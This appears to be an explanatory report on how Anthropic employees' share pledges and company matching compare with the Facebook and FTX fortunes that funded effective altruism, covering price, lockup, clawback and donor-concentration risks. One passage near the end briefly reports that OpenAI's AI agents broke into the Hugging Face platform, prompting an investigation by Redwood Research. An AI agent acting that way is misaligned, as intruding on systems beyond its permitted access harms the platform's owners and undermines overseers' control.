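# Anthropic employee giving compared with the Facebook and FTX fortunes that funded effective altruism

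## The three fortunes and how each reaches charities

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members give to causes including malaria prevention, farmed animal welfare and work on the risks of artificial intelligence. Much of the money has come from technology fortunes. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has given the most so far. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was another large donor until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. The next large source may be the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. About half of them take part in a program for giving shares to charity. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, a day after the company sold stock at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion.

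All three fortunes consisted largely of equity, which is part ownership of a company, held as shares or rights to shares. A charity cannot buy bed nets with equity, so someone has to sell it and someone has to choose where the proceeds go. Very rich donors often set up a foundation for this. People with less money or less time tend to use a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor gives up the money and takes the tax deduction now, and recommends grants later. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that these accounts have no annual payout requirement, so a donor can give away shares years before a working charity receives any cash.

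### Moskovitz: from Facebook to Coefficient Giving

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 to give away his Facebook fortune. Good Ventures provides the money, and a separate organisation does most of the research. It began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, which looks for the charities that achieve the most per dollar. It took the name Open Philanthropy and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

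Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, chooses causes before it chooses grants. It judges a cause by how many individuals the problem affects and how deeply, how little other donors already spend on it, and how much difference extra money could make (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Lead poisoning did well on all three criteria. It contributes to around a million deaths a year, and before 2024 philanthropists spent only $10 million to $15 million a year on it. Within a cause, staff look for the grants with the largest expected effect per dollar. They can estimate this roughly for lead, because blood tests show whether a programme works. For risks such as a bioterrorist attack, they rely on judgement and rank proposals against each other.

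For most of its history, the organisation did this work almost entirely for one couple. When it announced its new name on November 18, 2025, it also set out to serve more donors. It turned its programme areas into funds that any large donor can pay into, and it now draws up lists of possible grants for donors who prefer to choose their own. It invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch, and many Anthropic employees could now give that much. It had already tested pooled funding with a $125 million fund against lead exposure, which had twelve philanthropic partners, and a $120 million fund for economic growth and scientific progress.

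The organisation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, so roughly four-fifths still came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

Published totals for Coefficient Giving's funding have changed so fast that a figure's date matters more than its source. The organisation's press release about its new name gave a total of more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported $7 billion by September 2026, with $2 billion expected for that year. The latest count, in the Associated Press article *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), is more than $8 billion since 2014. The total rose by about $4 billion in twelve months, more than spending of $2 billion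 a year would produce. Rounding may explain some of the gap, and the later totals may also include multi-year commitments, such as the one to GiveWell that Coefficient raised to $1 billion in July 2026.

Moskovitz and Tuna also invested early in Anthropic. Pollard reports that they moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit from it personally.

### FTX: one large donor and many grantmakers

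Bankman-Fried presented his whole career as a way to fund charity, following the EA idea of "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate more. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn 2022) cites an estimate that his fortune was more than $22 billion at its height. He gave through several bodies, including a family foundation, Building a Stronger Future, and the FTX Foundation. He was the FTX Foundation's main funder, but three colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, also made major contributions. All four worked at FTX or at Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, so their money came from the same group of companies.

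The Future Fund was the part of the foundation that mattered most to EA organisations. It announced in February 2022 that it would support ambitious projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Its interests included AI safety, preventing catastrophic pandemics and effective altruism itself. It planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could distribute up to $1 billion, whereas Open Philanthropy took more than a decade to distribute $4 billion. The fund wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

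Its staff was tiny for such a budget. The announcement named four people: Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund; Leopold Aschenbrenner; Ketan Ramakrishnan; and Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who had helped found the EA movement. They made some grants on their own initiative and held an open call, which drew about 1,700 applications in a few weeks. They also tried regranting, which means giving many individuals a budget to award as grants on their own judgement.

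For its regranting programme, the fund at first invited 21 people and typically offered each of them between $250,000 and a few million dollars to use within about six months. A regrantor found a project, dealt with the applicant and recommended a grant. Staff then screened the recommendation, chiefly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and fit with the foundation's charitable purpose, before the foundation paid the grant. When it announced the programme, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reasoned that large funders often don't know about the best opportunities and that people with other networks might. The fund paid regrantors according to the quality and volume of their grants, and was less willing to approve money for organisations that EA funders already supported. The programme therefore spread the search for projects, and some of the judgement, among more people, but the money still came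 from the same source and staff kept a veto.

By September 1, 2022, the fund had awarded $160 million, according to Kahn. The EA Forum wiki's *Future Fund* entry puts its total grants at around $100 million. Both figures could be right, because some awards were never paid. For example, Kahn reports that the fund listed $7.5 million for Our World in Data, a research and statistics website, whose trustees turned the offer down after their own checks. When FTX failed, the fund's team resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

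### Anthropic: what employees give and what the company adds

Nobody knows how much of Anthropic's money will go to EA causes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, have distanced themselves from the movement. The ties are close all the same. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Dario Amodei and another co-founder, Jack Clark, have signed a public pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities, and that nearly 30 employees registered for a single EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026. (Transformer, a publication about AI, gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving.)

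Anthropic encourages giving by matching the shares employees pledge to charity with shares of its own. In 2022 it advertised jobs with a match of three shares for each share pledged, on up to half of the employee's equity grant. People who joined by the end of 2024 appear to have kept those terms. Later hires get one share for each share pledged, on up to a quarter of their grant. Canelakes confirms the two ratios from plan documents that Anthropic filed with its S-1, the document that describes a company to investors before it lists. The limits of a half and a quarter come from Anthropic's recruiting pages.

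If an early employee and a later hire are each granted 100 shares, and both pledge as much as the company will match, the early employee pledges 50 and Anthropic adds 150, so charity gets 200, twice the employee's entire grant. The later hire pledges 25 and Anthropic adds 25, so charity gets 50. Charity gets four times as much from the early employee because the higher limit doubles the amount and the more generous matching ratio doubles it again.

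Canelakes reports that about half of the staff take part, which would make some 2,650 donors if the workforce is 5,300, as Pollard puts it. Canelakes also cites an estimate that the news site TechCrunch made on the day trading began, with the shares at about $95. It estimated that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock and that Anthropic's match would add roughly $53 billion. The pledges average close to $9 million per participant before any match, but they will be uneven because people who joined when the company was small usually hold far more. The size of the match also suggests this. It comes to about $2.30 for every dollar pledged, and since Anthropic matches only at three to one or one to one, about two-thirds of the pledged stock would have to belong to employees on the older, three-to-one terms.

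Anthropic pays the match in shares, not cash. The other shareholders bear the cost because each existing share then represents a slightly smaller part of the company. At $95 a share, $53 billion is about 560 million shares, or a little over 3% of the company. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic gave investors before the listing included a non-cash expense for charitable giving, so they had some warning of this cost.

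The match does not reduce other shareholders' voting power, at least at first. Pollard reports that it consists of Class N stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares have the same economic rights as ordinary Class A shares but no vote, except where the law requires one. They generally turn into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a charity can sell them for what they are worth.

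Which charities receive the money then depends mostly on individual employees' choices. Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds, such as Daffy, and each employee can recommend grants from an account. An employee might choose a local food bank, follow GiveWell's research or give to one of Coefficient's funds. Asked before the listing how large Coefficient might become, Berger told Smith there was "basically no idea", because Anthropic's donors are individuals. Many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

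### The founders' pledge and the Public Benefit Fund

Press reports often add two further sums to the employees' money, and both are larger than what the employees themselves have pledged.

One is the founders' pledge. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80% of their shares, though the promise is not legally binding. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, counted about 1.69 billion shares among the seven and valued the promised part at $79.4 billion, using the price from the last private funding round. A month later, Pollard valued the same pledge at $112 billion, using the higher listing price of $83 a share. In March, when Anthropic was valued at $380 billion, Transformer had put the pledge at $37.8 billion, nearly ten times everything Coefficient had ever given. Coefficient's total has since grown to $8 billion,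 and Pollard's figure is about fourteen times that.

The other is the Public Benefit Fund, which counts as company giving because Anthropic owns it. Anthropic announced the fund in October 2026 and put in 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund could support nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, including workers affected by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund when it was announced. In late November, Anthropic was still promising details in the coming months. Anthropic also makes smaller gifts outside the fund, such as $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area.

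TechCrunch's widely repeated total of $156 billion for Anthropic's charitable commitments combines $23 billion in employee pledges, the $53 billion match and about $80 billion for the Public Benefit Fund. It excludes the founders. Employees are giving about 15% of the total, and the company supplies the rest. The pledges and the match, which both follow employees' decisions, together make up just under half of the total.

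Measuring the amounts as percentages of the company avoids the problem of changing share prices. On these figures, the founders have promised about 8%, the Public Benefit Fund holds 5%, the match would take a little over 3%, and employees have pledged between 1% and 2%. The total is about 18%, reasonably close to the "roughly 20%" that Anthropic gives for all its pledges and the fund together. At the listing price, it would be worth about $248 billion, some thirty times what Coefficient has directed since 2014, though nearly all of it is still in stock.

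The employees' share of this, with the match, most resembles the two earlier fortunes as a source of money for EA organisations, but it involves more people.

| | Moskovitz and Tuna | FTX | Anthropic employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of donors** | One couple; other donors supplied about a fifth of what Coefficient directed in 2025 | Four, with Bankman-Fried far ahead of the rest | Roughly 2,650, about half of the staff |
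| **Asset** | Mainly Facebook shares | Mainly stakes in FTX and related companies | Anthropic shares, plus the shares the company adds |
| **Vehicle** | Good Ventures, with Coefficient Giving as adviser | FTX Foundation, including the Future Fund | Donor-advised funds and other charities |
| **Who decides on grants** | Coefficient's staff recommend; Good Ventures funds | A small staff, plus regrantors whose choices the staff screened | Each employee, with or without an adviser |
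| **Has the money been paid?** | Largely: Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, though this may include future payments | In part: the Future Fund awarded $160 million by September 2022 and left many promises unpaid | Mostly not: about $76 billion in pledges and match at $95 a share, with most shares still tied up |

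## What happens when gifts depend on one company's shares

When people say that EA charities rely too heavily on equity, they can be referring to any of four risks. The share price may fall (price risk). The donor may not be able to sell the shares yet (access risk). The donor may change their mind or never get round to giving (follow-through risk). The fortune may never have rightfully belonged to the donor (ownership risk).

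A charity can limit its exposure to a falling share price by selling shares the day it receives them, and it can cope with a slow donor by waiting until the money arrives to spend it. Neither precaution helps much if the donor's wealth came from fraud, because the charity may then have to return money it has already spent.

### FTX: unpaid grants and returned gifts

The Future Fund's team resigned on November 10, 2022 (Fortune, 2022), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Grantees still waiting for part of the $160 million the fund had awarded had to look for money elsewhere.

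Bankman-Fried's family foundation had promised ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, $5 million for reporting on pandemics and bioterrorism, according to Kahn. The first payment came in February 2022, and ProPublica expected the others in April 2023 and April 2024. After the collapse, it learned that those payments were on hold, and its editors told staff that they would continue the project with other resources. An established newsroom can do this much more easily than a new organisation that hired its first employees because it had an FTX grant.

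All four risks played some part in this. Bankman-Fried's stakes in his own companies lost nearly all their value within days, and he could not have sold them quickly on a stock exchange because the companies were private. There were also doubts about follow-through, since, as Transformer points out, he had spent heavily on private jets and a penthouse in the Bahamas. But the underlying problem was ownership, because he had been using customers' deposits for his own investments and political donations. A run on the exchange exposed an $8 billion hole in customers' accounts.

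That hole gave the bankruptcy estate a reason to pursue the charities too, through clawbacks, which are legal demands for the return of money a company paid out before it failed. US bankruptcy law generally lets an estate go after payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing if the company was insolvent at the time and got nothing of similar value in return. A company gets nothing of similar value for a donation, so the charity is in a weak position even if it acted honestly.

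Effective Ventures was a pair of charities, one British and one American, which then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and several other EA projects. In 2023 the two charities settled with FTX's bankruptcy estate for $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. A law firm working for them had interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and found no evidence that anyone at the charities knew about the fraud. They still paid the full amount, using what they had received from FTX and money from other donors who had agreed to this use. Any money from those other donors went to FTX's creditors instead of the projects.

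Kahn notes that the Centre for Effective Altruism had already named the loss of major donors as a significant risk in its filings with the UK charity regulator, and hoped to manage it through better systems and financial forecasting. Forecasting helps a charity prepare for a drop in income, but is less useful when the charity faces demands to return money it received the year before.

The estate also owned a large stake in Anthropic. Bankman-Fried had invested $500 million in late 2021 for 13.5% of the company, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026). By 2024, Anthropic had issued more shares to other investors, which reduced FTX's stake to 7.84%. The estate sold it that year to raise money for customers. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* describes the first sale, to 24 buyers.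 The largest buyer, an Abu Dhabi investment company, paid $500 million. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had his first job, paid $100 million.

The FTX estate received about $1.3 billion in total for its Anthropic shares, some $800 million more than FTX had paid. EconoTimes (2026), in *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion*, values the same holding at $117.6 billion after the listing, by taking 7.84% of $1.5 trillion. That figure is too high, because Anthropic has issued many more shares since 2024, which would have reduced the stake further. Even a tenth of it would have more than covered the $8 billion shortfall. Bankman-Fried has criticised the administrators for selling, but they had customers to repay. The charities he had promised to support got nothing from the investment, even though it was an excellent one.

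### Meta in 2022: a large loss without fraud

Moskovitz's fortune, the other big one behind EA, was shrinking at the same time. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, fell about 64% over 2022, from roughly $336 to $120. They bottomed out in early November, about a week before the Future Fund's team resigned. Kahn put Moskovitz's fortune at $6.8 billion that month, less than a third of Bankman-Fried's at its peak.

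The fall in Facebook's share price was the only problem with Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune. The company had been on the stock market since 2012, so they could sell their shares on any trading day. They had been giving money away through Good Ventures for a decade. Nobody disputed that the fortune was theirs, and no bankruptcy estate asked their grantees to return money.

Even so, the fall changed what charities received. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, had tentatively planned to give $500 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2022, but cut this to $350 million. In November it paused most new commitments to work on the long-term future, which includes AI safety and preventing pandemics, while it reconsidered its bar, the least good per dollar it would accept from a grant. It had to raise the bar because it had less money to spend and FTX was no longer paying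 for some of the same work. Some projects that would have won a grant in 2021 could therefore be turned down a year later, even if they were just as good.

A funder that relies on one company's shares has good reason to cut back when the price falls. At the end of 2022, a funder had to sell about 2.8 times as many Meta shares as a year earlier to pay for the same grant. The price then nearly tripled in 2023, ending slightly above its level at the end of 2021. A funder that waited would have lost little, while one that kept up its grants by selling at the bottom would have missed much of the recovery. But when a funder waits, charities have to cover the shortfall, and a small organisation can't always put off paying its staff for a year.

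Meta is a closer precedent than FTX for a fall in Anthropic's share price, because Anthropic is also a real business whose shares could lose most of their value without anyone committing a crime. But the comparison probably makes gifts that depend on Anthropic look safer than they are. Meta was a mature and profitable company, and its shares recovered quickly, which no one could have counted on in November 2022. Moskovitz and Tuna also had one professional grantmaker that could decide which grants to protect, while Anthropic's employees will each make that decision alone unless they choose to share an adviser.

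### How far Anthropic's money is safer

The case for trusting Anthropic's money more than FTX's rests on three premises, all of which appear in Transformer's report from March 2026.

The premise that Anthropic sells a real product for real revenue is now much better supported. Sataua puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Grigera Naón reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter alone.

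Another claim is that Anthropic employees earned their shares legitimately. They received the shares as pay for their work, whereas part of the money Bankman-Fried spent belonged to FTX customers.

Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and has written about how Anthropic's wealth might affect charities, told Transformer that nobody would claw back employees' donations even if the whole AI industry collapsed. This seems right for the employees' own shares. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors could pursue what the company had given away, but these shares would have been gifts from employees. Anthropic's match is less clear-cut because the company is the giver, although issuing new shares doesn't reduce the assets available to pay creditors.

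So the argument deals better with the risk of ownership than with price. Revenue makes the shares unlikely to become worthless, but it doesn't justify any particular value. Four quarters like the last one would bring in $68 billion, so at the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, investors paid about $22 for each dollar of yearly sales. If they paid only $10, the shares would fall to about $38, even if Anthropic lost no customers.

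#### What a change in price does to the total

At the $95 share price, the $23 billion of pledges and $53 billion of matching stock in the TechCrunch estimate that Canelakes cites amount to about 0.8 billion shares. Each $10 change in the share price therefore adds or removes about $8 billion for charities. A fall to $38 a share would reduce the total from $76 billion to about $30 billion.

Anthropic's share price has already moved a great deal. Canelakes reports that the stock opened at $111.50 on its first day and closed at $87.64 two sessions later. It then fell below the offer price before recovering, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The latest record in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) is $123.18, reached on December 3. The table assumes the number of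 shares stays at 0.8 billion.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Employee pledges plus match |
|---|---|---|
| November 18, offer price | $83.00 | $66 billion |
| November 19, opening price | $111.50 | $89 billion |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | $78 billion |
| November 23, close | $87.64 | $70 billion |
| Low in the week of November 23 | $73.85 | $59 billion |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | $85 billion |
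| December 3, record high | $123.18 | $99 billion |

The shares rose by 15.9% on November 30. That added nearly $12 billion to the value of the pledges and match, more than Coefficient Giving has directed in its history. A charity would be unwise to budget for a sum that can change so much in a day.

Anthropic's match increases the size of the gift but doesn't make its value more stable, because the matching shares rise and fall in price with the pledged ones. If Anthropic had promised a fixed sum in dollars, a falling share price would have reduced only the employee's part of the gift.

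#### When employees can sell, and whether they will give

Most of these donors cannot currently protect their gifts by selling, because they are subject to a lockup, a period after a listing when insiders may not sell or transfer most of their shares. Anthropic's lockup lasts up to 180 days for most holders, which would be until mid-May 2027, but it could end sooner after the company reports its first-quarter results. The co-founders' lockup lasts up to 365 days, with some of their shares eligible for release about halfway through.

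The end of a lockup creates another problem because many people become free to sell at once. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, names insider sales and the end of the lockups as tests of whether the recent price can hold. The pledges and match come to about 800 million shares, compared with the 980 million that Anthropic's listing put on the market. If charities and donor-advised funds all sold their shares in the same few weeks, they might well push down the price they received. Selling slowly would leave them exposed to changes in the share price for longer.

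In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, when the company was valued at $380 billion. Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find willing sellers because many employees thought the company was worth more. The shares they kept have since roughly quadrupled in value. That gain may encourage them to keep holding shares they plan to donate, putting more charitable money at risk each time they choose not to sell.

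It is harder to judge whether donors will follow through. The founders' pledges are formally the weakest commitment. Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its S-1, and Canelakes notes that the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. An employee who has moved shares into a donor-advised fund cannot take them back, but may leave the money there for years.

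People who study philanthropy expect delays more than broken promises. David Callahan, the founder of the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first, partly because they are busy. He thinks Anthropic's donors will eventually follow through, if only because they will have more money than they could sensibly leave to their children. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he sees reasons for AI donors to move faster, since many believe the technology could soon transform the world or do it terrible harm. Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, says people in AI are already giving. His company runs donor-advised funds for Anthropic's staff, so he sees more of this giving than most people, but he also has an interest in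 saying so.

### Planning on money that has not arrived

If a large amount of money is likely but not certain, other donors and charities have to decide how much to do about it now. In December 2025, Kaufman argued that donors whose priorities are similar to those of Anthropic's staff should give sooner. He normally gave half his income and was thinking of using some of his savings to give more.

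His reasoning starts with a charity that expects $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year, once Anthropic's employees can give. If someone with $200,000 to donate gives it all now, the charity has $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If they give half now and half next year, it has $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. The second $100,000 would raise this year's budget by 9% or next year's by 1%, so it probably does more good now. Early money may also give the charity time to hire and train the people it needs to use the $10 million well.

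Kaufman's premises have proved fairly accurate. He used a possible valuation of $300 billion and a prediction market forecast of a listing around June 2027. The listing came seven months earlier, at five times that value. But most of the shares are still locked up, and no one yet knows how many employees will choose the charities Kaufman had in mind. His argument is weaker for a cause that employees are unlikely to support.

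Some people in AI safety are wary of this kind of planning because of what happened in 2022. The Future Fund seemed to have greatly increased the money available to their field, and people left well-paid jobs, some of which they had taken in order to donate, to start new organisations. Within months the money was gone, and more people were competing for the remaining grants, so funders could be more selective. One rough guess is that hundreds of people made career decisions they would not have made without FTX, though nobody seems to have counted. In 2026, before Anthropic had confirmed that it would go public, one of its employees warned against career moves that would be hard to reverse.

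This is a good reply to someone about to resign from a job. It is a weaker objection to Kaufman's advice to donors, because giving early does little harm if the forecast is wrong. If Anthropic's money never comes and other donors give $1 million in both years, the charity has $1.2 million in the first year and $1 million in the second, instead of $1.1 million in each, which is slightly inconvenient. The early gift becomes dangerous if the charity treats it as a first instalment and hires enough people to spend $10 million.

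GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is preparing more cautiously. Recipients need mobile phones to receive the transfers, and the charity offers them phones for about $15, usually deducted from the first payment. Pollard reports that GiveDirectly has raised investment to build a supply chain for many more phones. If the boom is smaller than expected, the charity will have more capacity than it needs, but the households it reaches can still use the phones.

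Kaufman's argument is also weaker if the largest funders expect much more money next year, because they should then bring their own spending forward until an extra dollar does about as much good in either year. A small donor would then gain little by hurrying. Coefficient Giving has begun to do this, raising its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026 because it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Berger said it wanted to spend faster in response. This weakens the case for rushing a donation to GiveWell's charities, but the case remains stronger for small organisations that Coefficient does not fund.

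Coefficient cut its support for GiveWell's charities four years earlier because Facebook's shares had fallen, and is now increasing it partly because Anthropic's shares have risen. It can probably afford to be wrong this time, since it still has the Facebook fortune behind it. If Anthropic's donors give later than expected, Coefficient will have given the charities some of that money sooner than it needed to.

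## How much rests on a few donors and advisers

After FTX collapsed, many people in EA concluded that the movement needed more donors, and Anthropic may now supply thousands. But a field can depend on too few people in three ways, and adding donors directly corrects only the first. A few people may own most of the money. A few people may decide where it goes, whoever owns it. Or there may be many donors whose wealth falls together or who make the same mistakes.

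FTX's regranting programme gave many people a say over what was mostly one man's money. The Anthropic money could instead belong to thousands of people who all hold the same shares and follow the same adviser.

Having many donors does less to steady total funding if their fortunes rise and fall together. If 2,650 donors had equal fortunes in 2,650 different companies, and each fortune typically rose or fell by 50% in a year for unrelated reasons, the gains and losses would mostly cancel out and the total would typically move by about 1%. If they all held shares in the same company, the total would move by 50%. Having several funders also helps less if they judge projects in the same way. If three funders each have a 30% chance of overlooking a good project, and they judge independently, all three will overlook it less than 3% of the time. If they think exactly alike, the chance is still 30%,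 the same as when applying to only one.

### Two large funders, then one

By one estimate made just after FTX fell, two sources had accounted for about 85% of EA's expected funding. The founders of FTX and Alameda held about 35% of the wealth available to the movement and were forecast to provide 28% to 40% of the year's grants for the long-term future. Having two big funders offered little protection in 2022, because both fortunes depended on volatile technology assets and shrank that year.

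One possible remedy was to ask rich donors to sell some of their shares and spread the money across other investments. But if FTX's founders had tried to sell a large part of the company, its price might have crashed, and a charity that pressed them to sell might have lost the donation. Donors who keep shares that rise in value can also give more later. Some people therefore thought it more practical to look for additional donors. One suggestion was older billionaires in traditional industries, whose wealth would be less likely to collapse at the same time as a technology fortune.

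In AI safety, those new donors were slow to appear. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (December 2024) that Good Ventures supplied more than half of the field's philanthropic money. Organisations it supported often got about 80% of their funding from it. Todd had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

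Good Ventures had also begun to withdraw from what *An update from Good Ventures* described as a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking. Todd's list included many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be sentient, outreach to high school students, and the "rationality community" around the web forum LessWrong. Other gaps remained because some think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American funder, and foundations cannot give to political campaigns.

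The change was small for Good Ventures but large for the groups it stopped funding. Todd guessed that organisations in all these categories had access to only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money, and that they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as other applicants to win a grant.

Some accounts exaggerated the withdrawal. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy rejected the claim that Good Ventures avoided any policy work even slightly right of centre. He said it had ruled out only some right-of-centre advocacy on AI, and that the boundaries were fuzzy and might change. Good Ventures later agreed to consider more proposals of this kind case by case. This change helps the groups concerned, but it also shows how much they depend on one couple's preferences.

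Coefficient Giving called for more donors in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). It acknowledged that it and Good Ventures held "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and said other donors could correct their blind spots. For example, it said it had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, while a smaller independent fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already paying for some of that research.

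Coefficient also said it could usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. One reason is that Good Ventures has left some good projects unfunded. Another is that many of Coefficient's best grantees want less than half of their money from any single source, so each dollar they raise elsewhere can bring in up to about one more from Good Ventures.

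The estimate comes from an organisation that is trying to recruit donors, but the reasoning is sound. However, a donor who follows Coefficient's advice makes the field less dependent on the Facebook fortune without changing who chooses the grants. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reported that money from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled that year. Ownership of the money therefore became less concentrated, while Coefficient's influence as an adviser probably grew.

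More recent figures suggest that its share of AI safety grants is falling. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 summary, estimates what each large funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Full-time staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy, a donor adviser | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
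| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Six smaller funders | About $30 million | About $50 million | 8 |

On these figures, Coefficient's share drops from about 72% to 56%, even though its spending more than doubles. The numbers are rough. Some money appears twice because funders give through each other, and Longview's 2026 figure assumes it keeps up its pace from the first half of the year.

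Much of the new variety in funding comes from the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation adds a separate owner and decision-maker, but also ties more of the field's money to the value of AI companies.

### Thousands of donors, one company

Anthropic money would belong to many more people. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and that he expected medium-sized donors to play an outsized role. A charity with 50 Anthropic donors can survive if one of them falls out with it or changes their mind. But having many donors wouldn't protect it from a fall in Anthropic's share price, which would make all 50 poorer at once.

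Other funders might not be able to fill the gap. A nonprofit now holds Moskovitz and Tuna's early Anthropic stake, so even the Facebook fortune has some exposure to the company. Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, warns in *Most donors get risk wrong* (2026) that if AI valuations crash, most of the movement's funding will crash at the same time, just when an extra dollar would do the most good. He urges AI employees to consider moving some of their wealth into other assets as soon as they can. This is more realistic than asking FTX's founders to sell would have been, because each employee holds a tiny part of a listed company.

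*Most Anthropic equity that will ever be used for longtermist* (2026) gives another argument for selling. An extra dollar will matter more if Anthropic does badly and money is scarce than if it does well and its donors have plenty. Donors who care about the total effect of everyone's giving should therefore prefer investments that do well when Anthropic does badly.

But this author's main reason for selling is to earn higher returns elsewhere, mostly by investing in other AI companies with borrowed money. Those investments protect a donor if Anthropic loses to a competitor. Lewars worries about a fall across the whole industry, and in that case borrowing makes the loss worse.

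The risk takes a particular form for groups that examine AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit, to help investigate how its AI agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face. Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient the previous November. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that as more of this money comes from AI shares, a fall in their price would cut the budget for scrutiny just as the need for it grew. It is plausible that the budget would shrink, but whether the need would grow depends on why the price fell. After a serious accident the need would be greater, but if AI proved less useful than investors had hoped, there might be less to scrutinise.

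#### Where the gifts may go

Anthropic's donors may also share opinions. Before the listing, one participant in the discussion thread *Possible Anthropic billionaires* said that people who think the world should ban superintelligent AI mostly don't apply for jobs at an AI company, and that those who do may come round to their colleagues' views.

Within AI safety, Transformer expected the money to favour organisations that test AI models, research on making them behave as intended, and practical proposals for governing them. It expected little to go to groups that want to halt AI development, such as PauseAI. Some of the money was also likely to go to politics. By March 2026, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to campaigns supporting four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener.

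Other causes will get something too. Employees who follow GiveWell would fund malaria medicine and bed nets, and Shorb expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. The Treasury secretary says at least one co-founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a US savings programme for children. That is very different from what EA funders usually support, and it shows that colleagues who agree about AI may still choose different charities.

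Estimates of how much will go to each cause are little more than guesses. One from before the listing suggested that about 7% of Anthropic's equity would fund good work on AI safety, or roughly $105 billion at the listing valuation. Employees would give nearly half of this, about 3.4% of the company. But their pledges and the match total less than 5% of the company, so about 70% of that money would have to go to good AI safety projects for the estimate to be right, unless employees give more than they have pledged. This seems too high for a group with such varied options.

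### The shortage of grantmakers

Very few people know how to spend this money, whatever the total. An estimate from March 2026 put the number of people who investigate and recommend AI safety grants at 30 to 60 worldwide, or 70 to 90 including managers and people in related jobs. If the smaller group directs the roughly $1.8 billion that funders expect to give in 2026, each person will be responsible for an average of $30 million to $60 million.

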